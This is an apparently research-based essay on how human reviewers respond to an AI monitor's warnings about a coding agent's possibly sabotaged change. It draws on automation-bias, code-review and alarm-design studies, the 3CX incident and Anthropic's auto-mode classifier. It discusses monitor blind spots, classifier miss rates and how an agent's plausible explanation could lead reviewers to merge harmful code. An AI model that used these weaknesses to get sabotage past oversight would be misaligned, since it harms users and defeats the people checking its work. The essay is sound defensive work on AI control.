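In Skitka's flight experiments, participants could check the automated aid against perfect instruments. A code reviewer has to choose between two automated systems that both make mistakes. The agent presents the change as finished work, and the monitor's warning contradicts it. Automation bias alone doesn't predict which one the reviewer will believe, because a reviewer could accept either the change or the warning without looking at the code.

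Skitka also studied disagreements between imperfect sources. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges from 50% upwards. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and they had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference.

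Participants given a similar story about a car's computer and gauges also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and dismissed them.

If reviewers behave like the students in these stories, they will side with whichever system they think is more reliable. But nobody tells reviewers how often each system is right, so they have to judge from experience. They may have spent hundreds of hours with the agent, mostly watching it produce working code, and seen only a few dozen warnings from the monitor, nearly all of them false.

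Accurate percentages could also mislead reviewers. If 1 change in 10,000 is harmful, 99.99% of the agent's changes are harmless. If the monitor had the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode, only 2% of its warnings would be correct. A reviewer who compared those two figures would always side with the agent. But the 99.99% applies to all of the agent's changes, and the reviewer is looking at one that the monitor has flagged. Among flagged changes, 98% are harmless and 2% are harmful, which is about 200 times the usual rate.

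### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how people judge an agent's code when everything visible suggests it works. The experiment had no monitor, so it measures the trust a warning would have to overcome.

The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. One had stopped checking after deciding that the AI was doing a good job. Another said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

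In the main experiment, 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, used a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The order varied between participants. Code with a silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

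Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but according to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general estimate of how often people catch hidden faults.

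The researchers traced what participants did in each task and found that in most of the failures, participants had done at least some checking.

| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop in the table is from 65 to 40. Many participants reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. To expose the billing defect by testing, they needed to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total was zero.

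A specific warning could help most at this point, because the reviewer then knows what to examine. The clinic warning, for example, identifies the lines and the outside address. A specific warning might not have helped in the five tasks where participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code.

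Participants' sense of their own thoroughness was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The difference also appeared among people who caught one defect and missed the other. A reviewer who feels sure of a change but knows they only skimmed it should therefore give more weight to the skimming than to the confidence.

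After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Just as many did extra checking as before, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If the feedback helped, reviewers are at a disadvantage with sabotage, because they may never learn which harmful changes they merged.

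The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant said they "felt low stakes". Developers responsible for real patient records might check the code more carefully. But a real change can be hundreds of lines long, and its reviewer may not have written requirements to test it against.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

When a failure was visible, such as a function that returned nothing, the checks failed and a comment told the participant what was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified these faults but give no separate success rate for fixing them. A high rate would be weak evidence that people are willing to heed a warning, because participants could not move on until the checks passed, whereas a reviewer who sees the clinic warning can merge the change immediately.

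Visible failures may also make people examine the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed one correct task in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may restore people's trust, but they call the evidence preliminary because the 11 tasks came from six people.

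The 9% fix rate is also hard to explain by a loss of alertness alone. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the round's visible failure, so if the effect of that failure had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Either the correct task left participants more trusting than they were at the start, or much of the difference is due to chance.

Even if the effect lasts for dozens of changes, it would give little protection against rare sabotage. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who discovers one harmful change will typically see thousands of harmless ones before the next.

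### Where automated comments direct attention

Reviewers can also trust a review tool too much, by treating its comments as a complete list of what is wrong. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted faults, which ranged from duplicated code to logic errors. The researchers analysed 72 reviews. Developers wrote a third of them from scratch, a third starting from comments by GPT-4, an older AI model, and a third starting from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as the work of an automatic tool.

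Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews listed an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, but the median share of planted faults found was half in both conditions. GPT-4's comments already covered 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers found few others themselves. Two outside developers rated the other issues GPT-4 raised as less serious than the planted faults. The automated comments also saved no time, because developers had to read them and check them against the code.

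GPT-4's comments influenced where developers looked. Developers commented on 484 different lines in total when they wrote reviews from scratch, but on only 371 when they started from GPT-4's comments, and they stayed close to the places it had pointed out. If other tools comment only on spelling and style in the clinic change, they may draw the reviewer away from the lines that copy the records. A monitor's warning can draw the reviewer to those lines instead.

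When developers received the complete list of planted faults, they usually kept every item on it. This shows that experienced developers will accept correct automated comments when no other source contradicts them. But keeping a comment had almost no downside for them, whereas a reviewer who acts on the clinic warning may have to delay their own change. The developers also kept most of GPT-4's minor points, so their high acceptance rate doesn't show that they were good at telling important comments from trivial ones.

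AI review has improved since that experiment. Yang and colleagues found that the share of known bugs the best review agent caught rose by about 24 percentage points over five months of 2026, although agents did much worse on private company code. As tools miss fewer bugs, developers have less reason to search the rest of the code, so any harm the tools do miss is more likely to get through.

### Treating silence as a sign of safety

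In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers at a large technology company corrected faulty code from a 2022 AI model. One version of the coding tool they used highlighted the parts that other programmers had changed most often in an earlier trial. In interviews, several participants said they took a lack of highlighting as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

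Their edits provide less support for this. Participants left 87.1% of the unhighlighted words and symbols unchanged with that version of the tool, and 79.3% of all the code unchanged with no highlighting. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 79.3% includes the faulty parts that the tool would have highlighted. Removing those parts, using the study's other figures, raises it to about 87%. So the highlighting doesn't seem to have made people less likely to edit the unmarked code, whatever they said about it.

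Treating silence as reassurance is what alarm researchers call reliance. It can be reasonable when the monitor is accurate, but silence is informative only about harms that the tool can detect. The same is true of a passing test:

odds of harm after a pass = odds of harm before × (share of harmful changes that pass ÷ share of harmless changes that pass)

For ordinary bugs, the ratio in brackets can be well below 1, because many faulty changes fail their tests. For sabotage like the clinic change, the ratio is close to 1, because the change does its assigned job and so passes tests of that job about as often as a harmless change would. The reviewer should therefore be about as worried after the tests pass as before. A clean result from a spelling or style checker is equally weak evidence about where patient records go.

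If four tools pass a change without examining where the data goes, the monitor's warning is the only evidence on that question. A reviewer who sees one warning beside four green ticks may still feel that the evidence is four to one in the change's favour.

### Whether it is a mistake to trust the agent

Trust in a good agent is often justified. People can't examine everything an agent does, and they would lose most of the benefit of using it if they tried. Skitka's students made more correct responses with an imperfect aid than without one. If 1 change in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who merged every change unread would be right 99.99% of the time. If a monitor with auto mode's error rates checked those changes, a reviewer who dismissed all of its warnings would be right about 98 times in 100 warnings.

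A reviewer's own experience is weaker evidence for such a low rate of harm than it may seem, however. If a share b of changes is harmful, and harmful changes occur independently, then

chance of seeing no harmful change in n changes = (1 − b)ⁿ

Suppose the reviewer has merged 100 of the agent's changes without a problem. Even if 1 change in 100 were harmful, a run like that would happen 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At a base rate of 1 in 100, 68% of the monitor's warnings would be correct. The reviewer would need about 300 harmless changes to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000.

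The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any harm, which is unlikely when sabotage breaks nothing. Months of working software show that the agent is competent, but they are very little evidence of whether it has also added something harmful.

Other evidence may still justify a low estimate of the chance of sabotage. For example, as of March 2026, Anthropic had not seen a model pursue its own goal in practice. A reviewer who thinks that sabotage is very rare and that this warning is probably false may well be right about both.

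Merging because a warning is "probably false" is a mistake, since checking takes little effort compared with the harm a leak would do. The flagged lines are worth reading even if the reviewer trusts the agent and doubts the monitor. A company can use the agent's track record to help decide how closely to review unflagged changes, but can't tell from it where this change sends the patient records.

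## Why a reviewer can check a warning and still approve the change

A reviewer can read the flagged lines and still make the wrong decision. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiments, a check always revealed whether the alarm was right, but reading code rarely settles the question so clearly. A reviewer can spend the full 15 minutes on the clinic change, study the lines that send the patient records, and still believe the warning is another false alarm.

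### Missing rare harm while looking for it

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Radiologists raised the concern first, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues with bringing it into research on visual search. In their 2005 experiment, people searching imitation baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

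Experts show a similar pattern in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the routine screening work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that routine screening had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight.

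The missed cancers were therefore visible. The six radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no prevalence effect, possibly because the task was easy. For the same reason, the effect might not occur when a warning leads straight to an obvious fault.

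In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect in computer security. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because automatic defences that stop more attacks also make people worse at catching the ones that remain.

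A reviewer who checks only flagged changes sees sabotage more often than the base rate, at a rate equal to the monitor's precision. With auto mode's error rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that precision is only about 2%, so sabotage is still nearly as rare among flagged changes as cancer was in the radiologists' routine work.

Any single form of sabotage is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has learned what the monitor's occasional correct warnings look like may similarly miss a new kind of harm.

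Evans and colleagues write that people who search for rare targets stop searching sooner and become less willing to call something ambiguous a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets present 10% and 50% of the time and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. A warning that identifies the suspicious lines should shorten the search and leave less time for attention to drift, but it does less to reduce a reviewer's reluctance to call ambiguous code harmful.

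Some of that reluctance makes sense. Let p be the chance that a flagged change is harmful before the reviewer looks at it. Let the strength of the evidence be the number of times likelier the reviewer's findings would be if the change were harmful than if it were harmless. Rejecting the change then has the lower expected cost when

strength of evidence > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of merging harm)

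If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence needs a strength of only 1 when p is 50%, but 49 when p is 2%. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore demand strong evidence from a monitor that is usually wrong.

The errors don't cost the same, though. Suppose a needless rejection costs $500 in delay and the clinic leak would cost the company $1 million. The required strength then falls to about 1/40, so the company should want the change held back even if the reviewer's findings were up to 40 times more likely for a harmless change than for a sabotaged one. For a reviewer who would bear the cost of the delay but lose only $5,000 from a leak, the required strength is 4.9. The same check can therefore justify rejection for the company and approval for the reviewer.

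Asking people to slow down may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

### Looking at harmful code without recognising it

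Unlike radiologists, who train for years to recognise tumours, many developers have little training in recognising harmful code, and a warning doesn't give them that knowledge.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional programming experience, to review a change of about 140 lines. The change contained one of two security flaws, both caused by unchecked user input. One was a textbook weakness that exposes a database to attack. The other let users benefit by entering a negative quantity and isn't associated with a famous attack. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without identifying it, and asked those who hadn't found it to look again.

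| | Well-known flaw | Less familiar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

Of the 80 people who missed the flaw at first, 60 still missed it after a correct warning. That proportion would be too high for reviewers in general, because these participants had already failed once, and those who thought they had found the vulnerability didn't have to look again. The warning was also much vaguer than one that points to a specific line of code.

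Some participants mistook an ordinary bug in the change for the vulnerability. This was the reason given in eight of the explanations for missing the less familiar flaw. A reviewer of the clinic change could likewise correct a clumsy error message near the flagged lines and think they had dealt with the warning. A few participants, however, had spotted the well-known flaw in their first review but doubted that it mattered until they saw the warning.

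*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a later study, tested what happens when reviewers know from the start to look for security problems. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it used an outdated method to protect stored passwords.

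| Instructions | Found the logging flaw | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, the instructions raised the share of vulnerabilities that developers found from 12% to 54%, counting the two flaws together. That is about four and a half times as many. The study also reports that developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Such a large gain from a short request suggests that many developers who overlook security problems are able to find them. A monitor's warning may have much of the same benefit by turning a general review into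 a search for harm.

The checklists made no significant difference beyond the request itself. Even with the shorter one, which the researchers had tailored to this change and its two flaws, more than half of the participants didn't notice that the code was copying passwords into a log, so asking about the right kind of problem evidently wasn't enough. The checklists didn't indicate that a flaw was present or where it was, so the results don't show how well a specific warning would work.

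Participants' explanations suggest why a specific warning could still fail. One participant looked at the outdated method but misjudged it, having "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". Another expected that "this could be configured in another part of the software", and a third assumed that somebody else would carry out a separate security assessment. By contrast, the only person to find the logging flaw without special instructions worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

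The reviewers were volunteers checking unfamiliar code online for a $5 donation to charity. Developers may take more care over software they are responsible for, and they would also know more about it. Reviewers of the clinic change needed to know that the address doesn't belong to the company or one of its suppliers, which they couldn't learn from the code alone. A developer who knows the company's suppliers might immediately see a problem that a better programmer from another team could miss.

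A reviewer can miss a fault without feeling unsure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people submitted most of the silent defects with high confidence. A reviewer who checks a warning and sees nothing wrong may be more confident in the change than before the monitor flagged it.

### How 3CX explained away a correct alarm

A reviewer may see exactly what triggered a warning and have a harmless explanation for it. Something close to this happened in March 2023 at 3CX, which makes internet telephone software. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a 3CX employee had installed a tampered copy of some trading software, which let attackers into the company. They then compromised the systems 3CX used to build its desktop app. The company had more than 600,000 customers, though the attack affected only some of their computers.

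The malicious app looked trustworthy because 3CX itself had apparently signed and shipped it, as Ducklin notes in *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk*. A digital signature shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether someone tampered with it before the company signed it.

The security company SentinelOne (2023) recorded a spike in detections of the 3CX desktop app from 22 March. Its software detected the app by its behavior and quarantined the installers by default. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that customers raised the alerts on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and advised customers to contact that company.

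3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes his email to the news site The Register, in which he said 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The check found no problem, so 3CX "considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". Galea added that such alerts were not unusual for internet telephone apps. 3CX repeated the check a few days later and got the same result. BornCity's *Additional information about the compromised 3CX desktop app* quotes a reply in which 3CX said it had asked SentinelOne for more information but never received any.

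On 29 March, a second security company, CrowdStrike (2023), reported malicious activity coming from the signed app. The next day, eight days after the spike began, 3CX issued a security alert confirming the problem and acknowledging that antivirus companies had flagged the program and in many cases uninstalled it. Galea told The Register that 3CX could understand the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike provided full details.

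The public accounts are not fully consistent. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* cites a forum post in which Galea dated the first report to the evening of 29 March, although customers had been posting about the alerts for days. TechTarget could not establish at the time whether 3CX's security team had investigated before CrowdStrike's report. The evidence that 3CX checked the app is therefore Galea's own account, which he gave after the dismissal had become embarrassing.

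If that account is right, the main mistake was choosing a check that couldn't settle the question. SentinelOne's alert concerned the program's behaviour, while a clean VirusTotal scan mostly means that other products don't yet recognise the file as a threat, so a newly tampered program can easily pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of harmless programs and 80% of newly tampered ones would pass. A pass would then multiply the odds that the program is harmful by 0.84 (0.80 ÷ 0.95), which hardly changes them.

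The second scan added even less evidence, because whatever let the file through the first time would probably let it through again. Two checks count as separate evidence only if they can fail for different reasons. The repeated all-clear may still have felt like confirmation. Rerunning the clinic project's tests for confirmation would be the same mistake.

The harmless explanation was still reasonable. False alarms about legitimate programs are common, and 3CX had built and signed this app itself. Companies that correctly dismiss a false alarm don't make the news, so we can't tell from this case how often such reasoning fails. 3CX was also answering questions about a program that customers already had, rather than reviewing code. But the people judging the alarm had built the program and had reason to hope it was safe, much like a developer reviewing a change their own agent wrote.

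3CX now has a forum section where customers can post any security or antivirus alert, and staff promise to take it up with the company whose product raised it. This makes staff responsible for getting an answer. In 2023, 3CX asked for more information, didn't get it, and kept treating the alert as false.

### Judging the change without the agent's explanation

3CX's staff had to think of a harmless explanation themselves, but a coding agent can supply one for any change, in fluent, technically detailed prose. If the reviewer asks about the outside address in the clinic change, the agent might answer that it belongs to a backup supplier.

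An explanation like this should reassure the reviewer only if harmless changes are more likely than harmful ones to come with it. If the agent can explain any change equally well, its explanation is almost no evidence that this change is harmless. The reviewer can still test the explanation by asking whoever manages the company's suppliers whether this one exists. Asking the agent again would be like running the second VirusTotal scan.

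One response is to hide the agent's explanation from whoever judges the change. Anthropic does this for auto mode's classifier by removing the agent's prose from the classifier's input, along with the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files the agent has read.

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it did worse on the test set of dangerous actions. Anthropic's engineers think a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. When the classifier received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The request is therefore worth keeping, because the change has to be judged against it.

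Even without the agent's account, a reviewer can find an innocent explanation. Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the classifier read too much permission into the user's own words. For example, a user asked the agent to tidy up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. A human reviewer can make the same error by deciding that a request to let patients "download their history" covers whatever the code does with that history.

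The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside, compared with 17% of the real dangerous actions. Perhaps this is because a user's request seldom looks like permission to send data to a stranger. If so, the clinic change should be among the easier ones to judge. But artificial examples may also be easier than real ones.

The design also has drawbacks. If the agent acts on an item that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish whether the agent looked it up or made it up. It also can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose written reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Anthropic regards monitoring that reasoning as a complementary defence.

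A human reviewer would lose more than the classifier does by not seeing the agent's description. The classifier evaluates one action at a time, but the reviewer may have to understand how eleven edited files fit together, and the description is often the quickest guide to them. Without it, each review would take longer, and reviewers who are already short of time would probably skip more checks. They would also learn less about why the code works as it does, which is one purpose of code review.

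The agent's description of its code can help a reviewer find harmful code. If the description mentions only a download function but the code also sends the records elsewhere, the mismatch is a reason for suspicion. A reviewer who never reads the description can still compare the code with the original task, but can't notice that the agent failed to mention something.

Reviewers could keep most of these benefits by reading the agent's explanation later. They would first read the task, the warning and the flagged lines, and write down what the code does and whether the task calls for it. They would then read the explanation and look for evidence for or against it. Anthropic's comparison involved an AI classifier, so it is only indirect evidence that this order would improve people's decisions.

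The order is also hard to enforce when the reviewer is the developer who set the task, as is common with agent-written changes. That developer may have followed the agent's progress for an hour and accepted its account of the work before the monitor posted a warning. A colleague who hasn't read the conversation could judge the flagged lines without that influence, but would know less about what the developer asked for.

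## What a warning should say, and when it should appear

A reviewer can settle the question about the clinic change more easily if the warning includes the right evidence. The monitor's designer decides what its warnings contain, whether they are graded, what they look like and when they appear. Researchers and companies have tested all these choices, though mostly in web browsers, hospital software and older bug-finding tools.

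### Showing the evidence

Developers at Google kept rejecting one correct warning because of its wording. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a check, introduced in 2014, that warned developers when they passed too many pieces of data to a text-formatting function. The check used static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. The function accepted only the placeholder "%s", but developers were using other placeholders that work in similar functions. About once a week, a developer reported the correct warning as a mistake because the number of placeholders in their code matched the number of pieces of data. The team then changed the warning to state that the function accepts only "%s", and the complaints stopped.

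The old text gave the conclusion without the fact behind it, so developers checked the warning by counting placeholders, which couldn't show whether it was correct. A reviewer who sees only "unexpected outbound request" on the clinic change might similarly confirm that the software routinely makes outbound requests, and move on. The Google case concerns a single check for honest mistakes, but it is a rare example in which designers changed only the wording of a correct warning and developers stopped dismissing it.

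Pointing to a place in the code helps only if it is the right place. In their study of code highlighting, Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried marking the words and symbols that the AI model had been least likely to generate. This was no better than no highlighting, whereas marking what other programmers had often changed made people faster and their edits more targeted. In one example, the first method marked a harmless function name that could have been many other things, while the second marked a "1" that should have been "-1". A monitor that flags whatever looks unusual could likewise point reviewers to harmless code.

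The researchers built the better highlighting from other people's corrections to the same code, which a real monitor would not have. Programmers wanted to know why the tool had highlighted something, and they preferred shading to exact probabilities.

For the clinic change, a useful warning would show which lines send data, what they send, where it goes and how this conflicts with the task. A bare label such as "high risk" leaves the reviewer to find all of this. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, most people checked even unreliable alarms when a check took seconds, so making a warning quick to check may matter more than making it persuasive.

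The evidence can also make false alarms less damaging. A monitor can establish that the code sends records to an outside address, but it can only infer that this is harmful. If the warning states the fact separately from the inference, the fact remains correct even when the address turns out to belong to an approved supplier. In Lees and Lee's study, drivers trusted a warning system more after false alarms they could understand, and reviewers may react the same way.

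More detail can slow a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes MetaMateCR, a tool that writes corrections in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these corrections. The engineers removed the delay by collapsing them, which left the fix to the change's author. A monitor could likewise show the key lines immediately and collapse its longer analysis.

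A ready-made correction has another drawback if the problem may be sabotage. A reviewer who accepts it removes the flagged lines with one click and may never ask why the agent wrote them or what else the agent changed.

### Grading warnings by likelihood

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the evidence is overwhelming or faint. A likelihood alarm has two or more levels that show how probable the danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people who had to track a target and also judge whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. An automatic system used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention and need not add to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants.

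In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested 44 students in the same simulated chemical plant. Three versions of the alarm each flagged 68 of 100 containers, about 29 of which were faulty. The students couldn't inspect the containers, so they had to rely on the signal alone.

| Version | Signal | Number of signals | Share correct | Number answered |
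|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with a graded alarm responded to every red signal and made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between versions of the alarm. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that students repaired about 16 of the 29 flagged faults with a one-level alarm, 18 with two levels and 20 with three. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

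The researchers also suggest that students who saw three alarm levels treated yellow as green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

Wiczorek and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which people answered about 70% of ordinary alarms. With a graded alarm, they answered 99% of the red signals and 31% of the yellow ones. When people could inspect the containers, they checked nearly all the yellow signals but obeyed most of the red ones without checking. They also completed more of their other work than people with an ordinary alarm. The graded alarm had shifted the cry-wolf effect to the yellow signals, which were more often right to ignore.

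Claude Code's auto mode could supply two such grades. Suppose a warning is red if both of the mode's passes flag the action and yellow if only the quick pass does. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a million actions would produce about 4,800 red warnings, 17% of them correct. They would also produce about 81,000 yellow warnings, roughly 1 in 780 of them correct. Reviewers who ignored every yellow warning would have 94% fewer warnings to review but would miss 11% of the correct ones.

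That is a good trade, but a red warning would still be wrong five times out of six. The false alarm rate that a grade needs in order to reach a given precision is

f = h × (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)

where h is the grade's hit rate, b the base rate and p the desired precision. If a red grade caught half of all harmful actions and was to be right 88% of the time, as it was for the students, it could flag only about 1 harmless action in 15,000. Auto mode's full system flags 1 in 250. Until monitors come much closer to that standard, the top grade should direct people to check the change, because they would usually be wrong to obey it outright.

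### Grading warnings by severity

Hospitals more often grade warnings by how bad the outcome would be. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to detect dangerous combinations of drugs. Only one of the hospitals displayed the warnings differently according to severity. The study covered 71,350 warnings over a year.

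| Share of warnings accepted | With severity tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009) explains that doctors at the tiered hospital could not continue with an order that triggered one of the most severe warnings. The 100% is therefore not evidence that the display persuaded anyone. The most severe warnings made up only 0.2% of the hospital's warnings, so they hardly affected its overall rate.

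The difference for moderately severe warnings is more informative. Doctors could override these warnings, but at the tiered hospital they had to take some action first. That extra step may explain part of the difference, as may other differences between the hospitals.

A severity label seems to have much less effect without such a step. Patient Safety Solutions also summarises research by Isaac and colleagues on electronic prescribing outside hospitals. Clinicians there accepted 9.2% of drug interaction warnings and were only slightly more likely to accept the high-severity ones.

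People also pay less attention to a label that is usually wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings that a large teaching hospital's software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most overrides were reasonable. The software searched too long a period for interacting drugs and ignored facts about the individual patient, such as heart measurements. One combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of the warnings.

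The same prescribers who overrode most of the software's warnings accepted 79.2% of the recommendations from pharmacists, who had looked at the patient's case.

Severity tiers would be less useful for warnings about sabotage, because nearly all of them would be labeled "critical" and the label wouldn't help a reviewer choose between them. A single risk score is also ambiguous, because "high risk" can mean that harm is likely or that the loss would be large. The reviewer needs to know both, since whether a check is worthwhile depends on the chance of harm multiplied by the loss. The warning can name the loss, for example "every patient's appointment history", and give the likelihood separately.

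### Making the safer choice prominent

A warning's layout can change what people do even when its wording has no effect. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the page that Google's Chrome browser shows when a connection to a website may not be private. They replaced technical terms with plain language and lowered the reading level from about grade 11 to between grades 6 and 7. They also used visual cues to promote the safe choice, a technique they call opinionated design. They made the safe option a bright blue button and the option to continue a grey link that users had to click "Advanced" to find.

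In the summer of 2014, the researchers randomly assigned versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome.

| Text | Layout | Share who did not continue to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the share of warnings that users heeded by 1.2 percentage points, and the grey version of the new layout raised it by another 26. Google then released that version to everyone, and the share rose from 37% to 62%.

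People's understanding improved much less. In separate surveys, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The share who correctly chose a hacker reading the email over malware infecting the computer was 37.7% with the old text and 49.2% with the new text, which is about what random guessing between the two answers would produce. When the warning concerned a bank's website, 18% correctly identified bank statements as the data at risk with either text. Most thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computers.

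The researchers tried to follow all the standard advice and found that parts of it conflict. A warning that is brief, simple and free of technical terms has little room for specifics.

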